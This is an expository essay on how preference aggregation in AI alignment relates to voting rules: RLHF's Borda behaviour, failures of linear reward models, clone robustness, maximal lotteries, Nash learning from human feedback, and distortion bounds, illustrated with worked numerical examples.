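The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the top-scoring response, even if the score was a mistake. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

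The method is popular because it asks little of each annotator and because the fitted function can score responses that nobody has judged.

### Why the fit follows the Borda count

Suppose the data contain every pair of options equally often, and the reward model can give each option any score. Let *p*(x, y) be the share of answers that favour x over y, and let σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), the Bradley–Terry curve with β = 1. The fit minimises the sum of −*p*(x, y) ln σ(*r*(x) − *r*(y)) over all ordered pairs. If we raise *r*(x) slightly, this loss changes at a rate of σ(*r*(x) − *r*(y)) − *p*(x, y), summed over the other options y. At the minimum the rate is zero, so

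Σ *p*(x, y) = Σ σ(*r*(x) − *r*(y))

The left side is x's Borda score divided by the number of people. Counting each option as beating itself half the time adds 1/2 to both sides. The right side then sums over all the options, so it is the same increasing function of *r*(x) for every option x. One option therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Ernst Zermelo published this equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results. Sometimes no finite scores minimise the loss, for example when one option wins every comparison. Developers can then add a small penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty only adds a multiple of *r*(x) to the right side of the equation, so the scores still rank the options in Borda order.

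In the running example, 51 people rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A. The fitted scores are 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 51% | 51% | 100% |
| Share implied by the fitted scores | 33% | 69% | 82% |

The fit gets every pair wrong, but A's two figures add up to 102% in both rows, as the equation requires. The scores imply that two thirds of people prefer B to A, when a narrow majority prefers A, and more data would not correct this.

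Training can magnify the result. If the reference policy gives the three options equal probability and λ is 1, the trained policy gives B 58% of the time, A 29% and C 13%. If λ is 0.1, it gives B 99.9% of the time.

The arguments for Borda's ranking also support the fitted order, but they don't justify the fitted scores. When people answer without noise, the gap between two scores depends on how many people agree, not on how much they care. If everybody slightly prefers x to y and there are no other options, the fitted gap grows without limit. An agent that used these scores to weigh risks could accept terrible odds for a trivial improvement that everyone favours.

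Replacing the annotators' votes on each pair with a single majority label can change the winner. According to the survey, many prominent projects do this and treat the dissenting votes as noise. Each *p*(x, y) in the equation is then 1 or 0, so the left side counts the majority contests that x wins, and the fit follows Copeland's rule. In the running example, this changes the winner from B to A.

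### How a restricted reward model can overrule everyone

A real reward model scores an unlimited number of responses with a fixed set of parameters, so raising one response's score also changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a simple case called linear social choice, where the reward and each person's preferences both follow weighted sums of a response's features. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can rank an option below one that everybody likes less, as can fits using a wide class of other convex losses.

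For example, suppose two of three people care only about how useful a response is, and the third cares only about how cautious it is.

| Response | Usefulness | Caution | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| Q | 41 | 91 | −0.009 |
| R | 45 | 70 | 0.46 |
| S | 80 | 68 | 0.88 |

All three people prefer Q to P, and the Borda count gives Q 5 points and P 2. But the best-fitting linear reward ranks Q slightly below P, even though the data include everyone's answers about every pair.

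R and S each beat P in two thirds of the answers, so a good fit places R well above P and S only somewhat above R. Usefulness rises by 5 from P to R and then by 35 from R to S, which doesn't match that pattern. Caution falls by 20 and then by 2, which matches it in reverse. The best fit therefore gives each point of usefulness a weight of 0.011 and each point of caution a weight of −0.020. Q is one point better than P on both, so it scores 0.009 lower. The unanimous preference for Q over P favors the opposite order, but P and Q are so similar that putting them in the wrong order barely increases the loss.

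The errors can be larger for responses outside the data. A new response with a usefulness of 80 and a caution of 98 would get a reward of 0.27, well below R's 0.46, even though all three people would prefer it to R.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a general explanation. When people disagree, large weights increase the loss because they produce confident predictions that many answers contradict. Disagreement therefore limits the total size of the weights, and comparisons that are common or involve very different options have the most influence on how the fit divides that total among the weights.

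They also prove that more flexible reward functions can fail in the same way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded parameters. Enough flexibility removes the problem from any particular example, because a model that can score every option freely follows the Borda count. But the construction for polynomials adds options as the degree rises, from 4 for a linear reward to 112 for degree 10, and a language model has far more possible responses than that. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers can fail too.

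These results are worst cases, so they don't measure how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response could then be better than another on every principle and still get a lower reward.

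### What the repairs cost

Fitting to majority labels only partly fixes the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that if the majority preferences form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, fitting to majority labels will return that ranking. In the small case, it is S, R, Q, P. But a majority label is the same whether 51% of people or all of them hold the preference, and Ge and colleagues also prove that every linear rule using only these labels sometimes overrules a unanimous preference.

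The paper's own rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position it places the option with the highest Copeland score that some linear reward could put there, without ever placing an option above one that everybody prefers to it. This guarantees unanimity and majority consistency. The computation is manageable, since the number of linear programs (a standard kind of optimisation problem) grows with the square of the number of options. The data are harder to get, because the developer must know or estimate the majority's view of every pair and whether it is unanimous. The rule also returns only a ranking, which many different sets of scores fit equally well, so an agent can't use it to weigh risks.

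Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary fit and change the data. They prove that a linear fit respects every unanimous preference if at least two people have different preferences and the differences between compared options have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions. In the small case, nearly all the comparisons trade caution for usefulness, and only one pair has an option that is better on both. If the comparisons were spread evenly, neither weight would be negative.

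Equalising the lengths of the differences is easy, because the developer can rescale them before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. The proof also assumes infinitely many comparisons and a linear reward. The fitted reward can still disagree with the majority's ranking, though that may not be a drawback. If 51% of people shared one set of weights and 49% another, following the majority on every pair would mean adopting the larger group's weights, and the result would reverse if two people in a hundred switched groups.

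### Paraphrases as extra candidates

Even an unrestricted fit depends on which responses the developer compares. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating another response drawn at random, so adding near-copies of one response changes the scores of all the others.

We can simplify an example from Procaccia and colleagues by leaving out the noise in people's answers. Of 100 people, 40 rank x over y over z, 30 rank z over x over y, and 30 rank y over z over x.

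| | x | y | z | Copy of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points with three options | **110** | 100 | 90 | |
| Borda points after adding a copy of z | 150 | **170** | 140 | 140 |

Nobody's preferences have changed, but y now wins because it beats z by 70 to 30, while x loses to z by 60 to 40. This matters in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions depends on the model's tendencies and on how the developer filters its output, not on what people want.

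A developer can merge exact duplicates before fitting. For near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how distinctive it is. They represent responses as points in a space, usually with an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text). A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights, and the fit ranks responses by their weighted win rates. If x, y and z each start with a weight of 1/3, adding a copy of z leaves z and the copy with 1/6 each, and x wins again.

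Adding a sufficiently close copy provably changes the rewards as little as we like, provided that people's utilities vary smoothly across the space. For copies that are merely similar, the correction is approximate. In one illustration, a response in the corner of a square has a weight of 0.375. Adding a neighbour a tenth of a side away gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42.

A test of the method used descriptions of Paris and a language model that simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The ordinary fit gave the highest average reward to romance, but switched to art when the data contained extra near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-copies. The test was designed to show the problem, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

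The developer no longer has to decide which responses are duplicates but still has to decide what counts as close, and the correction is only as good as that measure of similarity. An embedding may place two medical answers close together although they differ in one crucial dose. The weights also depend on the boundaries of the space, so a response can gain weight from a large region around it that contains nothing anyone would want to write.

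### Choosing the rule through the loss

If the loss function determines the voting rule, developers can choose a loss to get the rule they want. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) gives losses for two rules that respect majorities. One is Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of people's pairwise preferences. In the running example, the ranking A over B over C contradicts 98 preferences and B over A over C contradicts 100, so A wins.

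The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as the reward gap between two wrongly ordered options widens, while the Kemeny loss levels off at 1. For a pair in the right order, the Kemeny loss levels off at 0. As the step between these two levels becomes sharper, the total loss approaches the number of answers that the reward model contradicts. An and colleagues prove that the best fit then approaches the Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking the reward model can produce if it cannot produce that one.

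Their other loss is meant to implement Copeland's rule, but the proof covers only one pair at a time. When the loss is at its sharpest and the penalty on large gaps is negligible, it is −1 for each answer the scores match and +1 for each they contradict. Minimising the total therefore minimises the number of contradictions, which is Kemeny's rule again. Their experiments used synthetic preferences over five to nine options, with a separate score for each option, so the results don't show how the losses would work in a language model.

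Changing the loss doesn't restore unanimity either, because Ge and colleagues show that Kemeny's rule can also violate it when rewards must be linear. Where the loss is flat, training gets almost no signal from pairs that the model has confidently put in the wrong order, so the model may never correct them. At its sharpest, the loss depends only on the order of the scores, so their spacing is arbitrary. A developer can therefore use such a loss to choose the collective ranking, but not to obtain utilities.

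### Keeping several reward functions

Another approach preserves the disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favour one response equals the share of people who favour it. In the running example, we could give a weight of 0.51 to a function that ranks A over B over C, and 0.49 to one that ranks B over C over A.

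Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so there is probably no efficient method. But a small set can come close. Suppose we draw *k* people at random and give their reward functions equal weight. If a share *p* of the population prefers x to y, the expected squared error on that pair is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). So however large the population is, some set of 25 functions has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

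Developers can't observe anyone's reward function, so the proposed method trains the functions one at a time. Each new function learns from the gap between the observed shares and the shares the current set predicts, and the developer then readjusts all the weights. On four data sets, two to four functions matched held-out shares better than any single reward function could, and the gains tapered off at around six. That comparison favors the method, because a single function predicts that people agree unanimously on every pair. If 70% of people prefer x, its squared error on that pair is at least 0.09. The method also needs several people's answers to the same comparison, and in the largest data set, scores from models were used in place of people's answers.

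A calibrated set of functions can match the population on every pair and still misrepresent people's rankings. Suppose half the people rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked B over A over C and half ranked C over A over B, so a calibrated set could represent either population. If a system picked a function from the set at random and returned that function's favourite, it might return B half the time, even though nobody in the first population ranks B first.

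A chatbot can use such a set by showing several answers or by letting each user choose a function. An agent that has to book one hotel for a whole family still needs to combine the functions. Calibration doesn't help, because it depends only on how each function orders the responses and doesn't put the functions' scores on a common scale.

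## Majority margins and lotteries

An agent can also choose directly from the majority margins, without utilities or scores. If one option has a positive margin over every other, it is the obvious choice. When every option loses to another, as in a cycle, a rule called maximal lotteries chooses at random, with probabilities calculated from the margins. Germain Kreweras described the rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) lists economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists who have since rediscovered it.

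### A game between options

Suppose two players each name an option in secret. We then draw a principal at random, and the player whose option that person prefers wins a point from the other. The game is symmetric because both players have the same choices, and zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players name x and y, the first player's average winnings are M(x, y), the majority margin of x over y. If they pick their options at random from lotteries *p* and *q*, the average is

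Σ *p*(x) *q*(y) M(x, y)

over all pairs of options. A lottery *p* is maximal if this sum is never negative, whatever *q* is. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that at least one such lottery exists. When the number of principals is odd and nobody is indifferent between options, there is exactly one. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, study a generalisation, stable lotteries, in which one player draws several options at once.

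A strict Condorcet winner always gets probability 1. A player who always names the Condorcet winner never loses on average, and beats on average any lottery that sometimes names another option, so always naming the winner is the only maximal lottery. In the running example, 51 people rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A, so the rule picks A with certainty.

In Mishra's example of a cycle, output 1 has a margin of 10 percentage points over output 2, output 2 has 50 over output 3, and output 3 has 40 over output 1. A maximal lottery here must have an expected margin of zero against each output. Against output 1, this means 40*p*₃ = 10*p*₂, so output 2 is four times as likely as output 3. Against output 2, it means 10*p*₁ = 50*p*₃, so output 1 is five times as likely as output 3. The probabilities of outputs 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 50%, 40% and 10%. In any three-option cycle, each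 option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

An alternative's probability in the maximal lottery can fall even when the alternative only gains support. Suppose 35 people rank x over y over z, 25 rank y over z over x, 20 rank z over x over y, and 20 rank z over y over x. The maximal lottery gives x a probability of 1/3. If the last 20 people move x above y, x's probability falls to 1/5. Since y now loses to x more heavily, the players name y less often. That helps z, which loses to y but beats x.

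### Merging groups and adding copies

The main argument for maximal lotteries rests on two axioms. One, population-consistency, applies Young's consistency condition to lotteries: if two separate groups would both choose a lottery, so would the merged group. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the merged group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that never loses on average in either group can't lose on average in the merged one.

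Composition-consistency is a condition on options that everybody ranks next to each other, such as copies of the same answer. Adding copies of one option must not change the probabilities of the others, and the copies must divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only options. In an earlier example, 40 people rank x over y over z, 30 rank z over x over y, and 30 rank y over z over x. Adding a copy of z switches the Borda winner from x to y. The maximal lottery gives x 40%, y 20% and z 40%. With the copy added, x and y keep their probabilities, and z and the copy together have 40%. If a majority prefers z to the copy, z gets the whole 40%.

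Brandl and colleagues prove that, under background conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both axioms, and that no deterministic rule does. Drawing a person at random and taking their favourite satisfies population-consistency but divides probability wrongly between copies. Cubing the margins before solving the game satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. In Mishra's cycle, cubing would change the probabilities to about 66%, 34% and 0.5%. Together, the two axioms therefore determine how much weight each margin's size gets.

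Lotteries also remove the conflict between consistency and majority rule. Suppose the majority preferences of six people form a cycle, with two people ranking x over y over z, two ranking y over z over x, and two ranking z over x over y. In a second group of three, two people rank y over x over z and one ranks x over y over z. A deterministic rule that treats the options alike must declare a three-way tie in the first group, and if it respects majorities, it picks y in the second. Consistency then requires y to be among the winners when the groups merge. But x is the Condorcet winner of the merged group, beating each of the others by 5 to 4. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third in the first group and picks y with certainty in the second. Because the two groups have no lottery in common, consistency doesn't constrain the result for the merged group.

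The original proof treated a profile as a list of population shares. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to groups with a finite number of people, but still assumes an unlimited supply of possible options. If all options must come from a fixed finite list of four or more, other rules also satisfy both axioms, though any lottery they choose is still approximately maximal.

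The protection against copies also doesn't reliably extend to near-copies, which Halpern and colleagues note can change the lottery however similar they are. Suppose the running example gains an option A′, which 98 of the 100 people rank just above A. The other two, who belong to the majority, rank A first, B second, A′ third and C last. A′ now beats A by 98 to 2, A beats B by 51 to 49, and B beats A′ by 51 to 49. The maximal lottery previously picked A with certainty, but now gives B 96% and A and A′ 2% each. A developer who samples many paraphrases of each answer therefore can't rely on the axiom to stop them from changing the lottery.

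### Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* gives another argument for the rule. It applies Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions to preferences over lotteries, without requiring those preferences to be transitive. It represents them with skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, which Fishburn introduced in 1982. SSB utility assigns a number φ(*p*, *q*) to each pair of lotteries, rather than to each lottery. The number is positive if the person prefers *p* to *q*, and swapping the lotteries reverses its sign. φ(*p*, *q*) is the average of φ over the pairs of options that *p* and *q* might produce. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(*p*, *q*) is the expected utility of *p* minus that of *q*.

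The paper proves that Arrow's conditions can hold together in this setting, but only for a narrow class of SSB preferences. The theorem assumes at least four options, equal treatment of all people and a wide enough range of possible preferences. Under these assumptions, each person's φ between two options must be 1, 0 or −1. Such a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better outcome, regardless of how much better it is. With at least five options, the only rule that meets the conditions is to add up everybody's φ. For any two options, this total is the majority margin, counted in people, so the collectively best lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

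These preferences are unusual. Someone who holds them would give up a decent hotel for a 51% chance of a slightly better one and a 49% chance of one with bedbugs. Tom, whose utility for the decent hotel was 0.7, would refuse. People who maximise expected utility generally don't have these preferences, because utility gaps add up. If the best hotel is 1 above the decent one, and the decent one is 1 above the bad one, the best must be 2 above the bad. The two are compatible only if each person sorts the options into two groups, good and bad, and is indifferent within each. The rule then picks the option the most people consider good, as approval voting does.

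The class also allows cycles within one person's preferences. Suppose someone ranks a over b over c over d. They prefer getting c for certain to a gamble with a 40% chance of a and a 60% chance of d, because c is better 60% of the time. They prefer that gamble to a second one with a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of d, because the first gives the better result 40% of the time and the worse one 36%. But they prefer the second gamble to c. The paper argues that such a person can still choose consistently if every mixture of the options is available, because there is always a mixture at least as good as every other. It also cites a 2018 experiment that found significant evidence of these preferences.

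Evidence that some people sometimes choose this way doesn't make the theorem apply to a family of expected-utility maximisers. For them, the rule can even violate unanimity. Suppose Priya ranks x over y over w over z, Quentin ranks y over z over w over x, and Rosa ranks z over x over w over y. Each of x, y and z beats w by two to one, and the three form a cycle, so the maximal lottery gives each of them a one-third chance and w no chance. If everyone's utilities, from first choice to last, are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the lottery has an expected utility of about 0.63 for each person, while w has a utility of 0.8, so all three prefer w to the lottery.

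The theorem therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility by assuming that nobody cares more about one difference between options than another. The paper acknowledges that its version of utilitarianism does not account for how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. The goal is then to find a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other policy. A share of 50% is a margin of zero, so for a single prompt this is the game described above. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that its solution is a maximal lottery.

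In practice, a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, as in RLHF. Each player receives its win rate minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The resulting game has a unique equilibrium, in which each response's probability is proportional to

reference probability × exp(win rate against the policy itself / τ)

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better choices but don't always make the best one. The formula resembles the one for RLHF, but there the fitted reward follows a response's win rate against the responses in the data. Here the win rate is against the trained policy's own responses, so beating a bad response earns nothing once the policy stops producing it.

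The penalty has a large effect when margins are small. In the running example, with a reference policy that gives each option a probability of one third, setting τ to 0.1 gives A 47%, B 50% and C 3%. B is slightly ahead because the policy still sometimes produces C, which B always beats. With τ at 0.01, A gets 73% and B 27%, and with τ at 0.001, A gets more than 99.9%.

Munos and colleagues propose the Nash-MD algorithm to find the equilibrium. At each step, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy, and raises the probability of responses that do well. They prove that the policy converges on the equilibrium when it can set each response's probability separately. With some older methods, only the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would mean storing many copies of a large model.

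They argue that the result reflects a divided population better than RLHF does. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common and the majority preferences form a cycle. RLHF without a penalty always gives one response if one type is slightly rarer than the others, and always gives a different response if that type is slightly more common. The Nash policy gives each response about a third of the time in both cases.

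Munos and colleagues also tested their method on text summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The version that did best against an RLHF baseline won about 60% of comparisons, while one trained only against the initial model won 15%. They did not intend this as evidence that their approach is superior, because the two approaches relied on different learned models.

### No utilities to reuse

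An agent that knows the margins can compare any two gambles by their expected margin. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between B for certain and a plan that yields A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1. The plan's expected margin over B is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2 points, so the agent should choose B. It should choose the plan only if the chance of A is above about 98%.

But this doesn't give the agent a utility function. If the comparisons form a cycle, no assignment of numbers to the options can reproduce them all, and the result of comparing plans one at a time can again depend on the agenda. When a new option appears, the agent needs its margin against each of the others. A preference model can predict those margins for a language model's responses, but the agent still has to solve the game again.

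The expected margins also do not measure welfare. The 98% threshold depends only on how many people prefer each option, so it would be the same whether C were a slight disappointment or a disaster.

### Objections to randomising

Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would consider choosing a US president by lottery a failure of democracy. They think lotteries suit small decisions that a group makes often, such as where to have lunch, because good and bad luck even out over time.

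They also point out that the rule randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, which seems to be uncommon in political elections. Agents may face cycles more often because they usually have more options. In one simulation with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time with 50. Even then, the lottery usually involves few options. In simulations with up to 30 options, fewer than four had a positive probability on average.

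When a serious decision happens only once, there are no later draws to offset an unlucky one. In Mishra's cycle, the agent has a 10% chance of picking output 3, even though 75% of people prefer output 2 to it. Whatever a lottery over a three-option cycle picks, a majority would prefer another option, and they could reasonably object to being overruled by a random draw.

Repetition can also make randomising harder to defend. If a chatbot gives two patients different answers to the same medical question, it can't give either one a reason for the difference. An agent that draws again at each step of a task could book a flight to one city and a hotel in another. Drawing once between complete plans avoids this, but the two patients would still get different answers.

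The objection does not apply when the agent can divide something instead of drawing lots. In an example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, 100 delegates consider four budgets, three of which form a majority cycle. The maximal lottery assigns probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to those three. Using the probabilities as shares produces a single budget, with 25% for education, 27% for transport, 30% for health and 18% for the military. This assumes that the delegates value a blend of budgets as they would a lottery over those budgets, which rules out diminishing returns from spending more on one department.

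### A narrow majority decides everything

The running example has the opposite problem, because the rule picks A with certainty on a two-point margin instead of randomising. Yet on the 0-to-1 scale, B could be nearly twice as good as A, while A's total could be at most two points higher than B's. If two members of the majority adopted the minority's ranking, the rule would pick B with certainty.

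*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* treats this deference to majorities as an advantage. In its main example, two of five people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. RLHF favours red, which has 7 Borda points to blue's 6, while the maximal lottery picks blue. The paper describes RLHF's answer as counterintuitive because most people rank blue first. But on the same 0-to-1 scale, blue's total is 3 and red's is 2 + 3*r*, where *r* is red's average value to the majority. Red has the higher total whenever *r* is above 1/3, which is likely if second choices tend to fall near the middle. The rankings give no reason to expect more welfare from blue, so the case for it has to rest on a majority's right to decide.

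The welfare case for maximal lotteries is stronger when people's answers are noisy. If the majority in the running example hardly cared whether they got A or B, many of them would sometimes pick B, and A's narrow margin would disappear. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person gives one noisy answer that follows the Bradley–Terry model, no rule has a better worst-case welfare guarantee than maximal lotteries.

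## How much welfare a ranking-based choice can lose

Procaccia and Rosenschein's measure, distortion, puts a number on how badly a ranking-based choice could turn out. A rule's distortion is the largest possible value of

total utility of the best option / total utility of the rule's choice

over all profiles and all utilities that fit them. If the rule returns a lottery, the denominator is the lottery's expected total. A distortion of 2 means that the rule always achieves at least half of the available welfare. The bounds that follow assume that people rank options exactly in order of utility, without noise.

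### Why distortion needs a common scale

If utilities can be any non-negative numbers, every deterministic rule has infinite distortion. Whenever the agent picks x and even one person prefers y, that person might have a utility of a million for y and 0 for x, while everyone else has a utility of 0 for every option.

Choosing uniformly at random among *m* options limits the distortion to at most *m*, because the best option has a 1/*m* chance of being chosen. No rule can do much better. If *m* people all have different favourites, some option has a chance of at most 1/*m*, and the person who favours it might be the only one with anything at stake. Ebadian and colleagues conclude that rankings provide no significant information about total utility unless we restrict the utilities.

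Researchers therefore put everyone on the same scale in advance. The usual convention, unit-sum, requires each person's utilities to be non-negative and add up to 1. Another, unit-range, is the 0-to-1 scale of the running example. Like the normalisation methods described earlier, both conventions assume how one person's utilities compare with another's, and the guarantees hold only if that assumption is right.

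### Picking a single option

With unit-sum utilities and *m* options, the best deterministic rules, including plurality, have a distortion that grows in proportion to *m*². At least 1/*m* of the people rank the plurality winner first, and each of them gets a utility of at least 1/*m* from it, so its average utility is at least 1/*m*². No option can average more than 1, so plurality's distortion is at most *m*².

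A profile from Anshelevich and colleagues shows why no deterministic rule does better. Suppose there are ten options. Eight are each the favourite of an eighth of the people, and the other two are each the second choice of half the people. If the agent picks one of those two, its choice could be worth nothing, because everyone might value only their favourite. To rule that out, the agent has to pick one of the eight, say x. But x's supporters might be indifferent between all ten options, with a utility of 0.1 for each, while nobody else values x at all. The average utility of x would then be 1/80. Half the people might also divide their utility equally between their favourite and their shared second choice, which would then average at least 1/4, or 20 times as much as x.

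On the 0-to-1 scale, a favourite is always worth 1, so plurality's distortion is at most *m*.

Rules with better reputations do much worse on this test. Suppose three people rank four options, from best to worst, as x, z, w, y; y, z, x, w; and w, z, y, x. Everyone's second choice is z, which beats each of the others by two to one and has 6 Borda points, while the others have 4 each. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries all choose z. But if each person values only their favourite, z is worth nothing to anybody, so all three rules have infinite distortion on either scale. The Borda count still maximises expected welfare when utilities are uniformly distributed.

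### Why lotteries lose less

A lottery can reduce the distortion to order √*m*, but no further. The standard proof, which Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) reproduce in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, divides people into √*m* equal groups, each with a different favourite. In any lottery, at least one of these favourites, x, has a probability of at most 1/√*m*. Suppose x's group values only x, while everyone else gets 1/*m* from every option. Then x has an average utility of more than 1/√*m*. x's group contributes at most 1/√*m* × 1/√*m* = 1/*m* to the lottery's average utility, and everyone else contributes less than 1/*m*, for a total below 2/*m*. The ratio is therefore more than √*m*/2.

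The agent can't avoid this, because it doesn't know which group cares. But it can make sure that no large group goes unrepresented, which is how the Stable Lottery Rule of Ebadian and colleagues achieves order √*m*. The rule draws a committee of √*m* options from a lottery that is stable, meaning that for any option *y*, fewer than 1/√*m* of the people on average prefer *y* to every member of the committee.

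Such a lottery always exists, by the same minimax theorem that guarantees maximal lotteries. If a challenger draws y from any distribution, the agent can draw *k* committee members from the same distribution. Since all *k* + 1 draws are equivalent, the probability that a given person likes y best is at most 1/(*k* + 1), which is below 1/*k*.

With probability 1/2, the rule draws a committee and picks one of its members at random. Otherwise, it picks one of the *m* options at random. Let *W* be the average utility of the best option, y. Anyone who doesn't prefer y to the whole committee likes some member at least as much as y. For anyone else, the members' total utility is at most 1 below the utility of y. The members' utilities therefore add up to at least *W* − 1/√*m* per person on average. A random member has 1/√*m* of that total in expectation, which is at least *W*/√*m* − 1/*m*. A random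 option has expected utility of at least 1/*m*, which cancels the −1/*m*. Averaging the two cases gives an expected utility of at least *W*/(2√*m*), so the distortion is at most 2√*m*.

The same proof works on the 0-to-1 scale. An earlier and simpler rule by Boutilier and colleagues replaces the committee with a random draw in which each option's chance is proportional to its harmonic score. An option earns 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on. This rule does nearly as well as the committee rule when each person's utilities add up to 1, but on the 0-to-1 scale its distortion grows slightly faster than *m*^(2/3).

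These guarantees are for long lists of options. With four hotels, 2√*m* is 4, which is no better than picking a hotel at random.

### The best lottery for one profile

An agent that already has the rankings can calculate the lottery with the lowest worst-case ratio for those rankings, using a linear program that Boutilier and colleagues proposed. It therefore doesn't need a guarantee that covers every profile.

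With unit-sum utilities, any utilities that fit a ranking are a mixture of *m* extreme cases, in which the person's top *j* options are worth 1/*j* each and the rest are worth nothing. To check whether a lottery always achieves at least a share β of some option y's welfare, the agent finds the extreme case for each person that makes

utility of the lottery − β × utility of y

as small as possible, and adds up the results. If the total is at least zero for every y, the lottery passes. The linear program finds the lottery that passes with the highest β, and the worst-case ratio is 1/β.

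In the running example, 51 people rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A. On the 0-to-1 scale, A is worth 51 and B is worth between 49 and 100. If the agent chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise, the ratio is 100/(100 − 49*p*) when B is worth 100, and 51/(49 + 2*p*) when B is worth 49. The two ratios are equal when *p* is about 0.074.

| | Worst ratio if the agent picks A | Worst ratio if it picks B | Best lottery |
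|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities run from 0 to 1 | 1.96 | 1.04 | 1.038, with a 7.4% chance of A |
| Utilities add up to 1 | 3.88 | 4.12 | 1.60, with a 50.5% chance of A |

In the first row, the lottery is hardly better than B. In the second row, it is much better than either option, and A is slightly safer than B. The order changes because unit-sum utilities allow the 49 to be indifferent between all three options. If the 51 also value only A, then A is worth 67.3 and B only 16.3. So changing the convention about scale, which we can't check against the rankings, is enough to reverse which option is safer in the worst case.

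A plan with uncertain results is a lottery, so the agent can evaluate it in the same way. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between B for certain and a plan that yields A with probability 0.9 and C otherwise. B is the safer choice on the 0-to-1 scale, because the plan could be worth 45.9 when B is worth 100, a ratio of 2.18, whereas B could be worth 49 when the plan is worth 50.8, a ratio of 1.04.

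### Utilities as distances

Metric distortion puts people on a common scale in another way, by treating people and options as points in a space. A person's cost for an option is the distance between them. The distance is physical when a town decides where to build a library, and political scientists use similar models for voters and candidates. The agent knows only the rankings, not the locations, and wants an option with a low average cost. Distortion is now the cost of the chosen option divided by the lowest possible cost. Costs need no normalisation, as Shah (2026) notes in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, because everyone's distances are already in the same unit.

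No deterministic rule can have a metric distortion below 3. Suppose there are two people and two options, a and b, which are a distance of 1 apart. One person prefers a, the other prefers b, and the rule picks a. The person who prefers b might be standing at b, with the other halfway between the two options. Then the total distance from the people is 1 + 1/2 for a and 0 + 1/2 for b, a ratio of 3. If the rule picks b, the mirror image gives the same ratio. A coin toss gives an average total distance of 1, so its ratio is 2. No lottery can do better here, since it must pick one of the options with probability at least 1/2.

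With two options, majority rule attains the bound of 3. Let *D* be the distance between a and b, and suppose that at least half the people prefer a. Each of them is at least *D*/2 from b, because otherwise a would be further away than b. The average distance to b is therefore at least *D*/4. For everyone else, a is at most *D* further away than b, so choosing a adds at most *D*/2 to the average. Since *D*/2 is at most twice the average distance to b, the average distance to a is at most three times the average distance to b.

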